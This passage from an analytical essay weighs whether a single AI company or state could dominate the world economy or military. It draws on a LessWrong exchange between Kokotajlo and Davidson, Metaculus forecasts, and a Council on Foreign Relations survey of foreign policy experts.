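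In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo objects that people would copy new products at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times as fast as normal, a copy that took months to make would be obsolete by the time it was finished. Davidson replies that the copiers would have advanced AI too. Both are right under their own assumptions, and they mainly disagree about how far behind the copiers' AI would be.

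Davidson considers a single company less likely to succeed. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has $400 trillion. If the company began with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up, its capital would have to double almost every month. Nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion. Davidson originally expected capital to double about once a year. At that rate, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

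In the discussion he accepts that the company's AI might be far more capable by the start of the nine months, which would make monthly doubling more plausible. He still bets against the company because ASML, the Dutch firm with a near-monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines, could demand a large part of the gains or wait a few months and deal with a rival.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, challenges the link between wealth and control by pointing out that the American economy is 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate North Korea because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson concedes that his essay overlooked this, but replies that a much richer country might develop a way to destroy its enemies' nuclear weapons before they could use them. Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger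 Nuclear Deterrence*, also argues that a large lead in AI could undermine deterrence. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, agree that undermining deterrence could make one state unrivalled, but leave open whether AI will do this. It is therefore unclear whether a state facing nuclear powers would need a majority of world output to dominate them, or whether that would be enough.

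### Published forecasts

The forecasting site Metaculus has several questions about dominance. *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (Metaculus, 2023) contrasts a world with one supreme decision-maker, which could be a state or an AI, with a world of several powers. *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate* (Metaculus, 2024) is about the world economy, and *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024) is about military force.

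| Question | Date | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | October 2024 | 50% | 54 |
| Singleton | November 2025 | 33% | 59 |
| One company dominates the economy | December 2024 | 7% | 54 |
| One company dominates the economy | July 2025 | 3% | 58 |
| One company dominates the economy | June 2026 | 5% | 78 |
| An AI company is a military power | November 2025 | 6% | 59 |
| An AI company is a military power | June 2026 | 5% | 65 |

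The forecasters evidently think a singleton is much more likely than a company that dominates the economy within five years of AGI. This fits the difference in starting shares, although the groups of forecasters are small and the singleton question has no five-year limit. Forecasters also disagree widely. When the singleton forecast on Metaculus was 50%, the range was 17% to 74%.

Foreign policy experts are just as divided. Jessica Brandt and Adam Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (2026), surveyed 362 people for the Council on Foreign Relations. For 2035, 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens. Only 10% chose an answer near the middle of the scale. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. Even those who expected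 concentration expected two or three actors, so the survey gives little direct support to forecasts of a single dominant project.

### Observations that should move an estimate

If a company kept an advantage of about 1 for five years while expanding beyond software, that would be strong evidence for eventual economic dominance. One year of very fast growth is much weaker evidence, because dominance in the model requires a lasting advantage. If the company's costs per unit rose steeply with each new industry it entered, that would suggest a high *b*, especially if its smaller rivals in those industries did not see similar increases.

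Forecasters should also watch whether the leader's margin grows in months as well as in benchmark points. When all developers speed up, the gap in points can widen while the lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo found that he had confused the two in his own argument. He expected leading companies to "go quiet" and keep their discoveries to themselves. If they did, and their lead in months then grew, copying would be a weaker check on the leaders than it has been so far. Robot factories that doubled their own capacity in a few months would make Davidson's company scenario more plausible.

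Political events could matter as much as any of these. More than 60% of Brandt and Segal's respondents thought that nationalising a frontier laboratory would concentrate AI capabilities, and more than 65% thought that a major open-source release would spread them. In the share model, nationalisation raises the starting share from a company's to a state's only if the government also directs the wider economy. Evidence that AI could track every missile submarine and mobile launcher should change an estimate for the military route more than any figure for output.
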